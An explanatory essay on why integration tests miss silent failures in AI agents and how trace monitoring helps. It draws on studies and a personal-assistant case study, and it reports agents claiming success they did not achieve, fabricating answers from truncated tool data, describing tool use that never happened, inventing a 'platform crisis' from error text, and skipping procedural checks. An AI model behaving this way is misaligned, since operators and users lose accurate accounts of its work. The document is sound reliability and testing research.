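# Why integration tests miss silent failures in AI agents, and what continuous monitoring of execution traces adds

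## What integration tests check and how an agent can fail silently

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as calls to software tools, and reading their results. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, book travel and move data between systems. Before release, developers check agents much as they check other software, with automated tests that pass or fail. An agent can pass all of these tests and still, once in use, deliver a wrong result or do something its operator never permitted, while reporting success. Developers can write better tests, and they can also record each step the agent takes in use and check the records continuously, which is called trace monitoring.

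### Agents and the tests developers run on them

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes an agent as a program that runs in a loop, in which a model decides at each turn what to do next. Suppose the task is to export a shop's orders. The model reads the request and a list of available tools, then calls the tool that fetches orders. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, executes the call and appends the response to the text the model reads on the next turn. The model then calls another tool or declares the task finished. One pass from request to final result is a run. The harness also passes the model its context, manages memory and can save a trace, a structured record of the run.

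This design makes testing harder. Nobody knows in advance how many turns a run will take, and the same input produces different behaviours across runs, whereas a conventional service would do the same thing each time.

Software engineers classify tests by how much of the system they cover. Google's *Testing for Reliability* defines a unit test as a check of one function or class by itself, and an integration test as a check that several assembled components work together. Integration tests often replace a dependency, such as a database, with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. A system test, also called an end-to-end test, covers the whole system before deployment. Each test ends in one or more assertions, the conditions that decide whether it passes. For an agent, a unit test might cover the function that formats a tool call, and an integration test might run the harness against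 a mocked order service. Google cautions that failing tests generally prove that a system is unreliable, but passing tests don't necessarily prove that it is reliable.

Developers also run evaluations before release. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and scores its output. To evaluate an agent, developers set a whole task with success criteria and have the agent attempt it several times, because results vary between runs. This produces a success rate for each task, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, whereas an integration test gives a single yes or no about whether components fit together. The two overlap in practice, since an end-to-end test repeated twenty times with a live model is effectively an evaluation. Because developers choose the tasks for both, an evaluation can miss a failure for many of the same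 reasons as an integration test.

### Gray failure and silent failure

Engineers who run cloud services met a similar problem years before agents. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and attributes most cloud incidents to components that keep running but don't work properly. A gray failure occurs when a system appears unhealthy to at least one application using it but healthy to the observer, the part of the system that monitors its health. For example, a server's request-handling module may hang while another module keeps sending a periodic "heartbeat" signal. Recovery software that relies on heartbeats then treats the server as healthy, and customers get no answer.

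One kind of Azure incident resembles what happens in agent testing. Virtual machines had severe network trouble, caused for example by a driver bug. The monitoring software was working, but it received their heartbeats through a local channel on the host machine. That channel did not use the external network, so the software registered no fault until a user complained.

For agents, a silent failure is a run that deviates from what the user wanted or the operator permitted while the automated indicators in place report no error. It occupies the same corner of the grid that gray failure occupies in the model of Huang and colleagues:

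| | The run was as wanted | The run was not as wanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Indicators report no error** | Success | Silent failure |
| **Indicators report an error** | False alarm, or early warning of a fault | Open failure |

The comparison with gray failure is imperfect because in a gray failure at least one application has already detected the problem, whereas the person who receives an agent's finished work may not notice anything wrong for weeks.

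Whether a failure is silent under this definition depends on which indicators are in place. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies agents that query databases through APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from each other. If an agent misnames a filter, some APIs ignore it, count every record and return that number with a success code, so nothing in the response reveals the fault. A harness can expose the fault by sending two more queries, one counting the records that meet a condition and the other counting those that do not. The two counts should add up to the total, but if the API ignores the condition, each count equals the total and their sum is twice what it should be.

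In their experiments, unguarded agents built on seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a planted fault. When the harness ran the check and withheld any count that failed it, the figure dropped to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then answered that they could not determine the count, not because they found the correct one.

### An export of 14,000 orders

The following example is adapted from tianpan.co's *The Integration Test Mirage*, a blog post that offers it as an illustration and names no company or system. An agent has to export all 14,000 orders from a service that returns 200 orders per page, so a complete export takes 70 requests. The developers' integration test replaces the service with a mock that returns everything it holds in one page. The post describes the test only in words; in plain pseudocode it might read:

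```
orders_service = mock that answers any request with
                 status "OK" and its complete list of 200 orders

result = run_agent("Export all orders to orders.csv")

assert result.status == "success"
assert number_of_rows("orders.csv") > 0
```

In the test, the agent makes one request, writes 200 rows and reports success, so both assertions hold. In use, it does the same, and its single request returns 200 orders with a success status. The customer now has only one of the 70 pages, or 1.4% of the orders, and no error has occurred for an indicator to detect.

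APIs that silently return less than a program requested are fairly common. When Dip and colleagues asked 14 public research APIs for more records per page than the APIs allow, six returned fewer records with a success code and no error.

tianpan.co blames the test infrastructure and holds that the model reasoned correctly. That seems too kind to the model. A careful clerk who asked for all orders and received exactly 200 would wonder about the round number. Agents often don't, on the evidence of Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, who planted faults in the tools of four agents across 2,100 runs. When a tool refused access outright, 78.1% of runs ended with an honest failure, such as a report that the data was unavailable. When the fault was truncated but plausible data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent asserted as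 fact. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 after adding up the half of the rows it had received; the right figure was $48,750. The researchers call the mechanism "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or flagging it, and builds its answer on top.

Their agents ran on small and mid-range models, so the 38.3% may overstate the problem for the strongest models, but those probably still have it. Dip and colleagues also tested three GPT-5.6 models. Without a guard, these gave wrong counts in 70.2% of the faulted runs, almost as often as the open models. However, this test was hard because the service returned only a number and the agent had no records to inspect.

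### Four reasons why a passing test can miss the failure

Small changes to the export example show four separate reasons an integration test can miss a silent failure: the check is too narrow, the test environment differs from the real one, there are too few runs, or something changes after release.

The second assertion checks only that the file has more than zero rows, so it passes whether the file holds one page or seventy. Even if the developers ran the test against a full copy of the real service, with all 14,000 orders and real paging, it would still pass with only one page in the file. The first assertion is weaker because it relies on the agent's report. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent states at the end of a run from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

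*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this mismatch "false success" and measures how often it occurs. In 9,876 recorded customer-service runs from eight model families, false success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. It made up only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the state independently. About 6% of all runs, including successful ones, were false successes. Among failed runs of older coding agents that wrote an explicit status to a database, 75.8% recorded success.

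A check on the outcome would catch these cases, but it can miss violations of procedure. Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, since agents often find valid routes that nobody anticipated. A test built on that advice passes a support agent that issues the correct refund without first verifying the customer's identity. Such runs may be common. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark.

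If the developers tighten the check so that the number of rows must equal the number of orders in the service, the test still passes against the mock, because 200 rows match 200 orders. The test fails as it should only if the developers both tighten the check and run it against a service that splits its results into pages, as the real one does.

Graves, in *Larger Testing*, an account of practice at Google, uses the word "fidelity" for how closely a test reflects the real behaviour of a system. He explains that mocks lose fidelity because the engineer who writes a mock has usually not written the service it replaces, and may be wrong about how that service behaves. Hand-written test data also tends to cover only what its author thought of. Google's *Test Doubles* says that perfect fidelity may not be feasible and recommends larger tests against the real implementation as a supplement. However,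 larger tests run more slowly and fail more often for reasons unrelated to the code.

As a cheaper remedy, tianpan.co recommends recording real exchanges with a service, replaying them in tests, and deliberately corrupting some of the recordings, for instance with an expired page token. A recording of the real order service would contain the paging that the mock lacks. But without the stricter row count, the test would still pass the faulty export, because an agent that stops after the first page makes only requests that are in the recording.

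Even a faithful environment and a complete check may not be enough if the agent's behaviour varies. An agent might request all 70 pages on nine runs out of ten and stop after the first page on the tenth. A test that runs it once will pass 90% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for this variation, called outcome consistency, which is (2p − 1)² for an agent that succeeds at a task with probability p. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.64 for the agent above. The paper assesses 15 models on two benchmarks with this and other measures, including whether an agent withstands a rephrased instruction, and finds that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. An agent with a better average score can therefore still be hard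 to certify from a few runs.

The last reason is that conditions can change after a test passes. Suppose a shop has 150 orders when the agent goes live. They all fit on one page, so even a test that used real data, checked the exact row count and ran a thousand times would correctly pass. Months later, the shop takes its 201st order and the exports begin to fall short, though nobody has changed the agent. A smaller page size set by the provider, or a new version of the model, could have the same effect. A mock does not reveal such changes. Graves notes that if the real service's developers cannot see the test, nothing signals that it needs an update. Configuration can also change, and he reports that configuration changes are the leading cause of Google's major outages.

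The AWS guidance *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* describes a failure in which another team changes an input format, every dependency still responds, and monitoring shows a healthy system even though its results are wrong or incomplete. It recommends that developers simulate such changes in advance, which works for the changes they can think of. According to Google, past behaviour supports a prediction only if a system stays completely unchanged or its operators can confidently describe every change. Operators of agents will often meet neither condition, because other companies run the services their agents call and frequently the model too.

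### The arithmetic of long runs and rare failures

Agents often need many steps to finish a task, and small error rates add up. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and the agent never repairs one, a run of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, about 60% of fifty-step runs succeed (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). For 95% of them to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

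*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the success rate falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. Because errors compound, a small improvement in per-step accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible. The paper explicitly makes both assumptions as simplifications, and its experiments show why neither is safe.

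The 60% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If every step has a 1% chance of error, the share of fifty-step runs without errors could be anywhere from 50%, if no run has more than one error, to 99%, if the errors cluster in a few bad runs. The error rate per step doesn't determine where in that range an agent falls. The rate can also change during a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and had them keep a running sum as words came in one at a time. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best performer in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, which had to answer without intermediate reasoning, was below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later on. Models that reason at length before answering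 did not show this effect, so a constant rate may be a fair approximation for them.

The assumption that agents never repair an error is too pessimistic for visible errors, but it is closer to the truth for silent ones. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents recovered and gave the correct answer in 60.0% of runs in which a tool call timed out. Truncated data looks like a successful result, so the agent has no cue to retry. In 91% of the runs with truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once.

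A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 100 test runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), so developers will most likely miss it. At 10,000 runs a day in actual use, the same failure occurs about ten times.

If an agent completes 100 test runs without a detected failure, its developers can say with 95% confidence that it fails on no more than about 3% of runs. This bound is the solution of (1 − f)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, where f is the failure rate. At 10,000 runs a day, it would still allow nearly 300 failures. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. This calculation assumes that the test runs are a random sample of real use and that the check recognises every failure. Repeating one export request 100 times bounds the failure rate for that request alone.

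Developers can use a limited number of runs to forecast rare behaviours. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces a particular unwanted behaviour. The largest probabilities they observe grow predictably with the number of queries, and they use that growth to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. To use the method, developers need to know which behaviour they are looking for, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis, and how to recognise it. The developers of the export agent could use it once they knew to look for missing pages.

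## How thoroughly ten widely used agents are tested

A harness is ordinary software, so developers can measure how much of it their tests check. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured this for ten open-source agents, each with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub. Most write or repair software, but the ten also include OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, and Browser Use, which operates a web browser. On average, the tests ran less than half of the code that handles the model's output and caught a third of the faults the researchers planted there.

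Developers may not have written the tests they need, in which case they should write them. Or perhaps no test written before release could have caught some of the failures, and then trace monitoring would be hard to do without.

### Harness code that depends on the model

Much of a harness's code, such as the code that loads settings or connects to the company hosting the model, runs the same way whatever the model replies. Xiong and colleagues built an analysis tool to separate this code from the code that reacts to the model. The tool marks every statement that calls a model, then follows the output through assignments, function arguments and return values, and marks each statement that uses the output or runs only because of it. It repeats this until it finds no new statements to mark.

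When a reply contains a tool call, the lines that look up the tool, parse its arguments and run it count as model-dependent. On average, model-dependent code makes up 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches, the possible outcomes of decisions such as "if" statements. The higher share of branches makes sense because much of this code decides what to do with a reply.

### Coverage and mutation score

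Suppose the developers of the order-export agent add a safeguard to its harness. If the model declares the task finished while pages remain, the harness fetches the next page and asks the model again:

```
if reply.finished and pages_left > 0:
    fetch_next_page()
```

Line coverage is the share of lines that run during the tests, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur. A test with a one-page mock runs only the first of these two lines, and the condition is always false, so both measures are 50%. If the developers add a test in which the model stops with two pages left, both rise to 100%.

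Tests can cover all of these lines and still pass when one of them contains a fault. To measure how well the tests detect faults, a mutation tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small artificial fault. One mutant might have `pages_left > 1` in place of `pages_left > 0`, so the safeguard never fetches the last page. If the new test asserts only that the agent reports success, it passes on the mutant as well, and the mutant survives. If it asserts that the file holds every order, it fails and "kills" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

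The table gives the three measures for the model-dependent code of five of the agents, and the average of all ten:

| Agent | Purpose | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| GPT Researcher | Research reports | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| Browser Use | Browser automation | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
| OpenClaw | General-purpose assistant | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
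| Kimi Code | Coding | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Average of all ten | | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

Kimi Code's result suggests that the low averages reflect how teams currently test, since at least one team has managed to test nearly all of this code. Higher coverage alone would not catch all the remaining mutants, though. No test ran 38% of the mutants, but tests ran another 26% and still passed, as the narrow assertion in the example did. Even Kimi Code's tests, which run 93% of the lines, miss 29% of the mutants. Some of those probably don't change the program's behaviour, so no test can catch them.

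Xiong and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that model-dependent code gets too little attention from testers. Line coverage is lower for this code than for the whole project in eight of the ten agents, but average branch coverage is slightly higher, at 41% against 37%. Developers seem to undertest these agents in general. The figures cover only each project's automated test suite, and some teams may also test this code in evaluations with a live model.

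### Which decisions go untested

The researchers drew a random sample of 700 decisions from the model-dependent code and classified them by hand. The tests exercised every outcome of only 26% of these decisions and missed half of them entirely.

Tests fully covered 38% of decisions about tool calls, a comparatively high share. A tool call follows an explicit schema, a list of permitted fields and their types, so developers can easily write valid calls and vary them. Tests fully covered 50% of the rules that permit or forbid an action, though the sample held only 30 such rules. A test can replace the function that applies the rule with one that returns yes or no.

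The figure was only 14% for decisions that coordinate an agent's steps or its sub-agents, and about 18% for both error recovery and the handling of tool results. The gap in testing how agents handle tool results is directly relevant to silent failures, because incomplete data, such as a single page of orders, reaches the agent as a tool result. To reach any of these decisions, a test has to recreate the earlier calls, their results and the state the agent has built up. Free text from the model is also hard to test, because nobody can list all the forms it might take. Tests missed 60% of the decisions that depend on it.

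A recreated situation has to follow the harness's contracts, the rules for what its components pass to each other and in what order. For example, each tool result has to match the call that produced it. Kimi Code's developers have built reusable helpers for this purpose, which produce mocked model replies with all the required fields, play back valid sequences of replies, and imitate the model's provider with local servers. OpenClaw's tests also contain many mocks, but its developers set them up case by case, so each new scenario takes more work.

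In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) found that 36% of coding agents' commits (saved sets of changes) that changed tests also added mocks, compared with 26% for other contributors. Extra mocks don't help if they break the contracts, but Hora and Robbes identified mocks by the names used in the code, so they couldn't tell how many were accurate.

### What better tests could catch

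Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, a tool that writes the missing tests. It finds model-dependent code that no test runs and prompts a language model to write a test that reaches it. The prompt includes instructions to respect the contracts, for instance by building up the history that the code expects and by placing each mock where the program uses the real component. The model can also look up definitions in the agent's code, for example to find which fields an "Action" object needs when the code under test expects one. HarnessTester then runs the test, refines it and moves on to the next piece of untested code.

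With two hours per project and a small model, GPT-5-mini, HarnessTester raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points, almost twice the gain of a version without contract support. This is better evidence for the importance of contracts than the comparison of Kimi Code with OpenClaw, because the two versions were otherwise the same. But the improvement was uneven. OpenClaw's mutation score rose by only 0.39 points, or 185 of almost 47,000 mutants.

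To see whether such tests find real bugs, the researchers collected 250 bugs that developers had fixed and that no existing test exposed. HarnessTester received the faulty program and the bug's location, but no description of the bug. A bug counted as detected if a generated test failed on the faulty version, passed on the repaired one and, on manual review, exposed the same bug. HarnessTester detected 43 bugs, the version without contracts detected 15, and the best general-purpose test generators detected 2. Another seven of HarnessTester's tests met the first two conditions but were false alarms. One of them left out a required field and checked that the harness still worked.

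HarnessTester therefore missed 207 of the 250 bugs, or 83%, even though it was given their locations. In normal development, nobody has a bug's location or a repaired version to compare with. However, the model calls for all 250 bugs cost only $78, and a stronger model with a larger budget would probably find more.

HarnessTester wrote tests for 100 functions in the current version of each agent's codebase, without any known bugs to target. The researchers inspected every failure by hand and identified 122 bugs, of which 88 were previously unknown. They could report only 77 of these, because the other 11 were in Roo Code, whose developers had closed its repository to new reports. Developers have confirmed 69 of the 77. Model use cost about 67 cents per bug, excluding the researchers' time.

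At least one of these bugs was a serious silent failure. Browser Use can save a history of the agent's actions, with passwords and other secrets masked. If a secret was in a list inside another list, the masking code skipped it and wrote it to the file in plain text, without any error. The generated test put a fake credential in such a list, saved the history and checked that the credential was not in the file. The developers then changed the code to mask secrets in lists at any depth.

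Many agents lack tests that their developers would know how to write. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined the repositories of 157 open-source agent projects. They found conventional tests in 87% of them and tests related to security or safety in 61%. Only eight projects, or 5%, had tests for prompt injection and similar attacks, in which text on a web page or in a file steers the agent away from what its user asked for. Among the projects where the reviewers judged that untrusted content could influence an agent's actions, 98% had no such test. The study counted tests without measuring their quality, so its figures may overstate how well some projects are tested.

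Dai and colleagues recommend that for every powerful action, such as running a shell command, developers write a test that fails if someone removes the required approval or other safeguard. This is manual mutation testing, focused where a fault would do the most harm. Nothing about agents prevents developers from writing such tests, so this gap too reflects how they currently test.

### Tests that check the agent's path

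A developer can also write assertions about how the agent arrived at its result. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this, based on work at BMW and Amazon Web Services. During a test, the harness records a trace with one span for each operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and the assertions refer to those spans.

In one of their tests, a customer gives an assistant for drivers his new phone number and asks it to update his data. The test checks that the agent called the update tool with the right number and ignores the wording of the answer, so it also works if the tester translates the request into German or Chinese. Another agent diagnoses outages in cloud services. Because several services produce similar errors, a test checks that the agent reads a description of the system before it reads the error logs.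 Checking the order of steps would also catch the support agent that issues a correct refund without first verifying the customer's identity.

Kohl and colleagues combine this with mocked model replies. To test whether the driver assistant can book an appointment for winter tyres, they script the opening turns of the conversation and then let the live model take over. With scripted replies, developers can repeat a test exactly and examine how the harness handles a rare model reply, but they cannot learn how often the model would give that reply in use. Kohl and colleagues also warn that an integration test that mocks every component provides no real insight into the integration.

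Most of the testing tools they surveyed could record traces but tested only the agent as a whole, so the proposal addresses a limit of current practice. They report that failures became quicker to diagnose, but they did not measure how many more faults the tests caught, so it is unclear how much the proposal would help.

HarnessTester and assertions on traces both depend on a person or existing code to indicate what to check. The original export agent had no code for paging. Tests could run every line of its harness and kill every mutant, and the agent would still export only one page, because there was no faulty line to find. An assertion that the agent made 70 requests would expose the fault, but only a developer who was already thinking about paging would write it.

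### When there is no rule for the right result

In testing, an "oracle" is whatever determines whether a result is correct. The oracle is obvious for a sum or a row count, but not for much of what agents do. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied bug reports from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. In 3,037 reports, they found 255 bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular kind of reply and the harness mishandles it.

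Silent errors were the largest group, at 108 of the 255, compared with 71 crashes. Their true share is probably higher, since users can report only what they notice. In one case, Codex had edited several files when its harness shortened the long conversation to a summary that left out the edits. Codex then made a new plan as if it had just started. In another, Codex said it had opened a browser's developer tools and inspected network traffic, but it had no access to those tools and the harness had no record of the calls.

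Developers could have caught some of the 255 bugs with ordinary tests. For example, Gemini-CLI lost part of a message that described a code change because the message contained backticks and the shell treated the text between them as a command. A test with one such message would have caught the bug. Another test could shorten a long conversation and assert that the summary lists every edited file.

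The invented inspection is harder to catch before release. A program could compare the steps an agent claims with the calls in its trace, but a test would catch the error only if the model invented something during that run. Two thirds of the silent errors (72 of 108) began when a model ignored an instruction or made a false claim. Such replies are usually fluent and well formed, so the harness accepts them. This is a limit of testing itself, because developers can't list in advance every way a plausible reply may be wrong, and a finite number of test runs won't produce them all.

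Repairs are difficult for the same reason. Of the 67 bugs in which the model ignored its instructions, developers changed the harness for 11 and attributed 22 to the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers save the reply that triggered a bug and mock it in later tests, so they can check a repair without waiting for the model to repeat the mistake. This protects users only after the bug has occurred once, and in both Codex cases a user found that first occurrence.

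## A personal assistant that failed while 4,286 tests passed

A user also noticed most of the silent failures in a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026) describes the system from its operator's perspective. The system runs on a Mac mini and connects OpenClaw to several companies' models. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its user WhatsApp messages, such as digests of new research papers. Over eight weeks, the operator wrote a postmortem for each of 22 silent incidents, giving a full account of its causes and effects, and published a study of them in June 2026.

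By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. A governance check is a small program that checks whether the system follows a written rule, such as never giving the agent more than 12 tools. These tests and checks passed during most of the incidents, though there were far fewer at the start (Wu counted 692 tests and 36 checks in early April).

The 4,286 tests are unit tests, so this case is weaker evidence about integration tests than the large number makes it appear. Many of the failures arose where two programs interacted, and integration tests would have been the natural way to look for them.

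### Five classes of silent incident

The study sorts the incidents into five classes by mechanism. Eight incidents fall in the class of omissions and forensic blind spots, four in fabrication, and ten in the other three classes combined.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and platform quirks | Code behaves differently on the machine where it runs | Scheduled jobs start without the user's phone number |
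| Mismatched design assumptions | Code, and often its tests, rest on a wrong belief about another component | A program expects every model reply to have the same number of lines |
| Error swallowing and dilution | An error occurs, but the programs that pass it on lose it or its cause | An exhausted quota turns into "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Chained fabrication | The system turns an error into plausible output | A digest reports a crisis that never happened |
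| Omissions and forensic blind spots | Nobody carries out a necessary step, or a diagnostic tool misleads | Nobody schedules a finished job |

Wu's posts describe the phone-number failure, which fits the environment class. Three scheduled jobs lacked a short prefix that loads the user's settings, so the phone number fell back to a placeholder, +85200000000. For three days, the jobs' WhatsApp notifications reached no one, and the logs contained no errors. A later scan found 51 places where the system's scripts sent a message and discarded any error returned.

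Tests are worst at catching mismatched assumptions, because the same person often writes the code and the test. One program read the model's replies by position, taking the title from one line and the next field from the line after. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field moved up, and the user received messages with a separator string as the title. In another incident, the tests used a heading format that the real calling program never produces. All 12 tests passed while the system sent three message windows instead of four. The one-page mock in the order-export example has the same flaw.

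Dilution occurs only when an error passes through several programs in a row and loses detail at each one. An evening digest failed two days in a row with "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Daytime jobs had used up the backup model provider's free quota, and the provider's response included that reason. But the response passed through three programs before reaching the user, and each dropped a little more of it, so the final alert contained nothing anyone could act on.

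### How an error message became a platform crisis

The study calls failures involving fabrication "fail-plausible" and treats them as a worse form of gray failure, because the observer misses the fault and also gets a convincing false account. In the clearest case, the failure began with one malformed character.

Every night a job reads about 290 notes in two steps. The first prompts a model to extract noteworthy points, or "signals", from portions of the notes, and the second prompts a model to find patterns across all the signals. One night the notes included scraped text with half of a two-part Unicode character, which can't be encoded without the other half. The program writing the request stopped partway through, so the adapter, which forwards requests to the model providers, received an incomplete request and returned HTTP 400, the code for a malformed request.

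So far this was an ordinary, visible error. However, the extraction program printed its error messages to the same channel as its results, and the calling program collected everything on that channel as signals. In simplified form:

```
signals=$(extract_signals notes)      # collects whatever the program prints

# inside extract_signals, when a request fails:
echo "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON"       # before the repair: becomes a "signal"
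echo "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" >&2   # after: goes to the error channel
```

The store of signals filled up with copies of the error message. The model in the second step, which was instructed to find connections, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. There was no crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The digest was unrelated to the real attack on the company, which happened later, in July 2026.

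The operator added several defences, but the decisive one was `>&2`, which keeps error messages out of the data. An integration test could have caught the fault earlier by running both steps with an adapter that returns an error and asserting that no error text reaches the second model call. Someone would have had to think of that combination, but a careful tester might have, because failed requests are common.

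A conventional program would probably have crashed if it had received "HTTP Error 400" in place of a list of signals, but a language model accepts any text. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that even in a normal agent loop, a tool's failure reaches the model only as text in its history. In the nightly job, that text didn't even have a label marking it as the result of a failed call.

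Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a label matters in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from mid-2025, 688 questions that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of a fictional account, and made the tool fail every time. They counted a reply as dishonest if it asserted a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for declining, such as an invented policy. When the tool returned the status "error", none of the model's replies were dishonest. When the tool returned "ok" but the value was unusable, the share of dishonest replies ranged from 3.5% for truncated output to 45.3% for values replaced by "[REDACTED]".

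The figure for truncation is low, although the agents studied by Kaynar and colleagues fabricated most often on truncated data. The truncated data in that study looked complete, whereas Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, so the model could detect that the value was missing.

The invented crisis doesn't fully fit either result, because the model could read the word "Error". My best guess is that the prompt made the difference. It instructed the model to find patterns in material that was supposed to be notes, and gave it no way to answer that the material was broken. Sethi and colleagues found that adding one sentence, which requires the model to state whether retrieval succeeded before it answers, cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. None of the nine agent frameworks whose prompts they examined includes instructions for what to do when a tool fails.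 The added sentence may work less well in open-ended writing, where no single missing value reveals the failure.

In another of the four incidents, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received the alert's follow-up task and told the user to change a privacy setting on the computer. An evening digest, given a list of the day's research papers, announced that a version of the user's project had been publicly released, although that version existed only in an internal list of changes.

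The remaining fabrication came from a fallback program, not a model. When the model call for a weekly review failed, the program sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded that a model had written it. The result looked plausible enough that nobody noticed for weeks. Other harnesses have done something similar. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by groups of agents. In 45% of the failures from the collection's hand-built systems, a provider's content filter crashed the run and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

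### Thirteen hours of empty replies

OpenClaw can wake an agent at intervals to check whether anything needs attention, a feature it calls a heartbeat. The agent's instructions for these checks are in HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* advises users to leave the file empty, or with only comments, if they don't want heartbeat calls. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), an agent that finds nothing to report should reply with exactly "HEARTBEAT_OK". The software removes this marker and discards the reply if 30 or fewer characters remain, so the user doesn't receive empty reports.

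After dealing with an alert, the assistant wrote some "task complete" notes to a file it named HEARTBEAT.md, which to the model was just a plausible name for a scratch file. Because the file now had content, the heartbeat instructions took effect, and the model began to answer the user's messages with "HEARTBEAT_OK". The gateway, which passes messages between the agent and the user, removed this marker as designed and had nothing left to send, so the user got no replies for 13 hours.

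No component clearly had the bug. The agent had permission to write files, the runtime followed its rules for the reserved file, and the gateway was right to strip the marker, so tests of each component would pass. The operator fixed the problem by intercepting the agent's writes to reserved files and substituting a version that contains only comments.

A developer could now write an integration test for this failure, with a mocked model that writes to each reserved file and a check that the next user message still gets an answer. To write it before the incident, the developer would have needed to suspect that the agent might pick that filename.

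### Checks that ran no code

Each governance check is an entry in a configuration file, and a program reads the entry and runs the code in it. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name from the one the program read. With invented field names, the fault looks like this:

```
entry:     { name: "at most 12 tools",
             script: "assert number_of_tools <= 12" }

program:   code = entry.get("code", "")   # no such field: empty text
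           exec(code)                     # runs nothing, raises no error
           report("pass")
```

The 67 checks belonged to 21 of the system's rules and would make up 8% of even the final total of 827. The study gives the duration as "months", but at least 31 of the 67 had been empty for less than three months when it appeared, because the system had only 36 checks on 9 April.

The summary of the checks had a related fault. It counted results with the status "fail" but ignored those with the status "error", so the audit printed "all invariants hold" even though some checks had crashed.

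The operator found the 67 empty checks through a practice the study calls sabotage validation. Whoever adds a check must break the rule it protects, confirm that the check fails, and then undo the change. This applies the idea behind mutation testing by hand to the checks themselves. In this case, a new check still passed after the sabotage. The practice also exposed checks that searched the code for a required phrase and found it in their own source, so they would have passed even if the phrase had disappeared everywhere else.

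Sabotage is worth doing because it takes little effort and proves that a check can fail, which a long series of passes doesn't. But the person who writes the check also chooses the sabotage, so it can't reveal kinds of violations they haven't thought of.

### Who noticed, and after how long

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the incidents, often through a remark as simple as "didn't receive yesterday's analysis". The operator now spends 30 minutes a week using the product as a user would, with no coding allowed. According to the study, the operator continued to find more problems this way than through the automated checks.

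The near-zero share for unit tests means little, because a fault that a test catches before release never becomes a silent incident. The 70% is more informative because it compares a human reader with the other ways of noticing faults in use, but it is a rough share from one unusually attentive operator. A company with thousands of users can't read every output, and its users may not know what they should have received.

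The operator has also begun to automate the reading by using a model to check the previous day's output for faults. These checks found real faults, including a fabrication, but also flagged a truncation that had not occurred.

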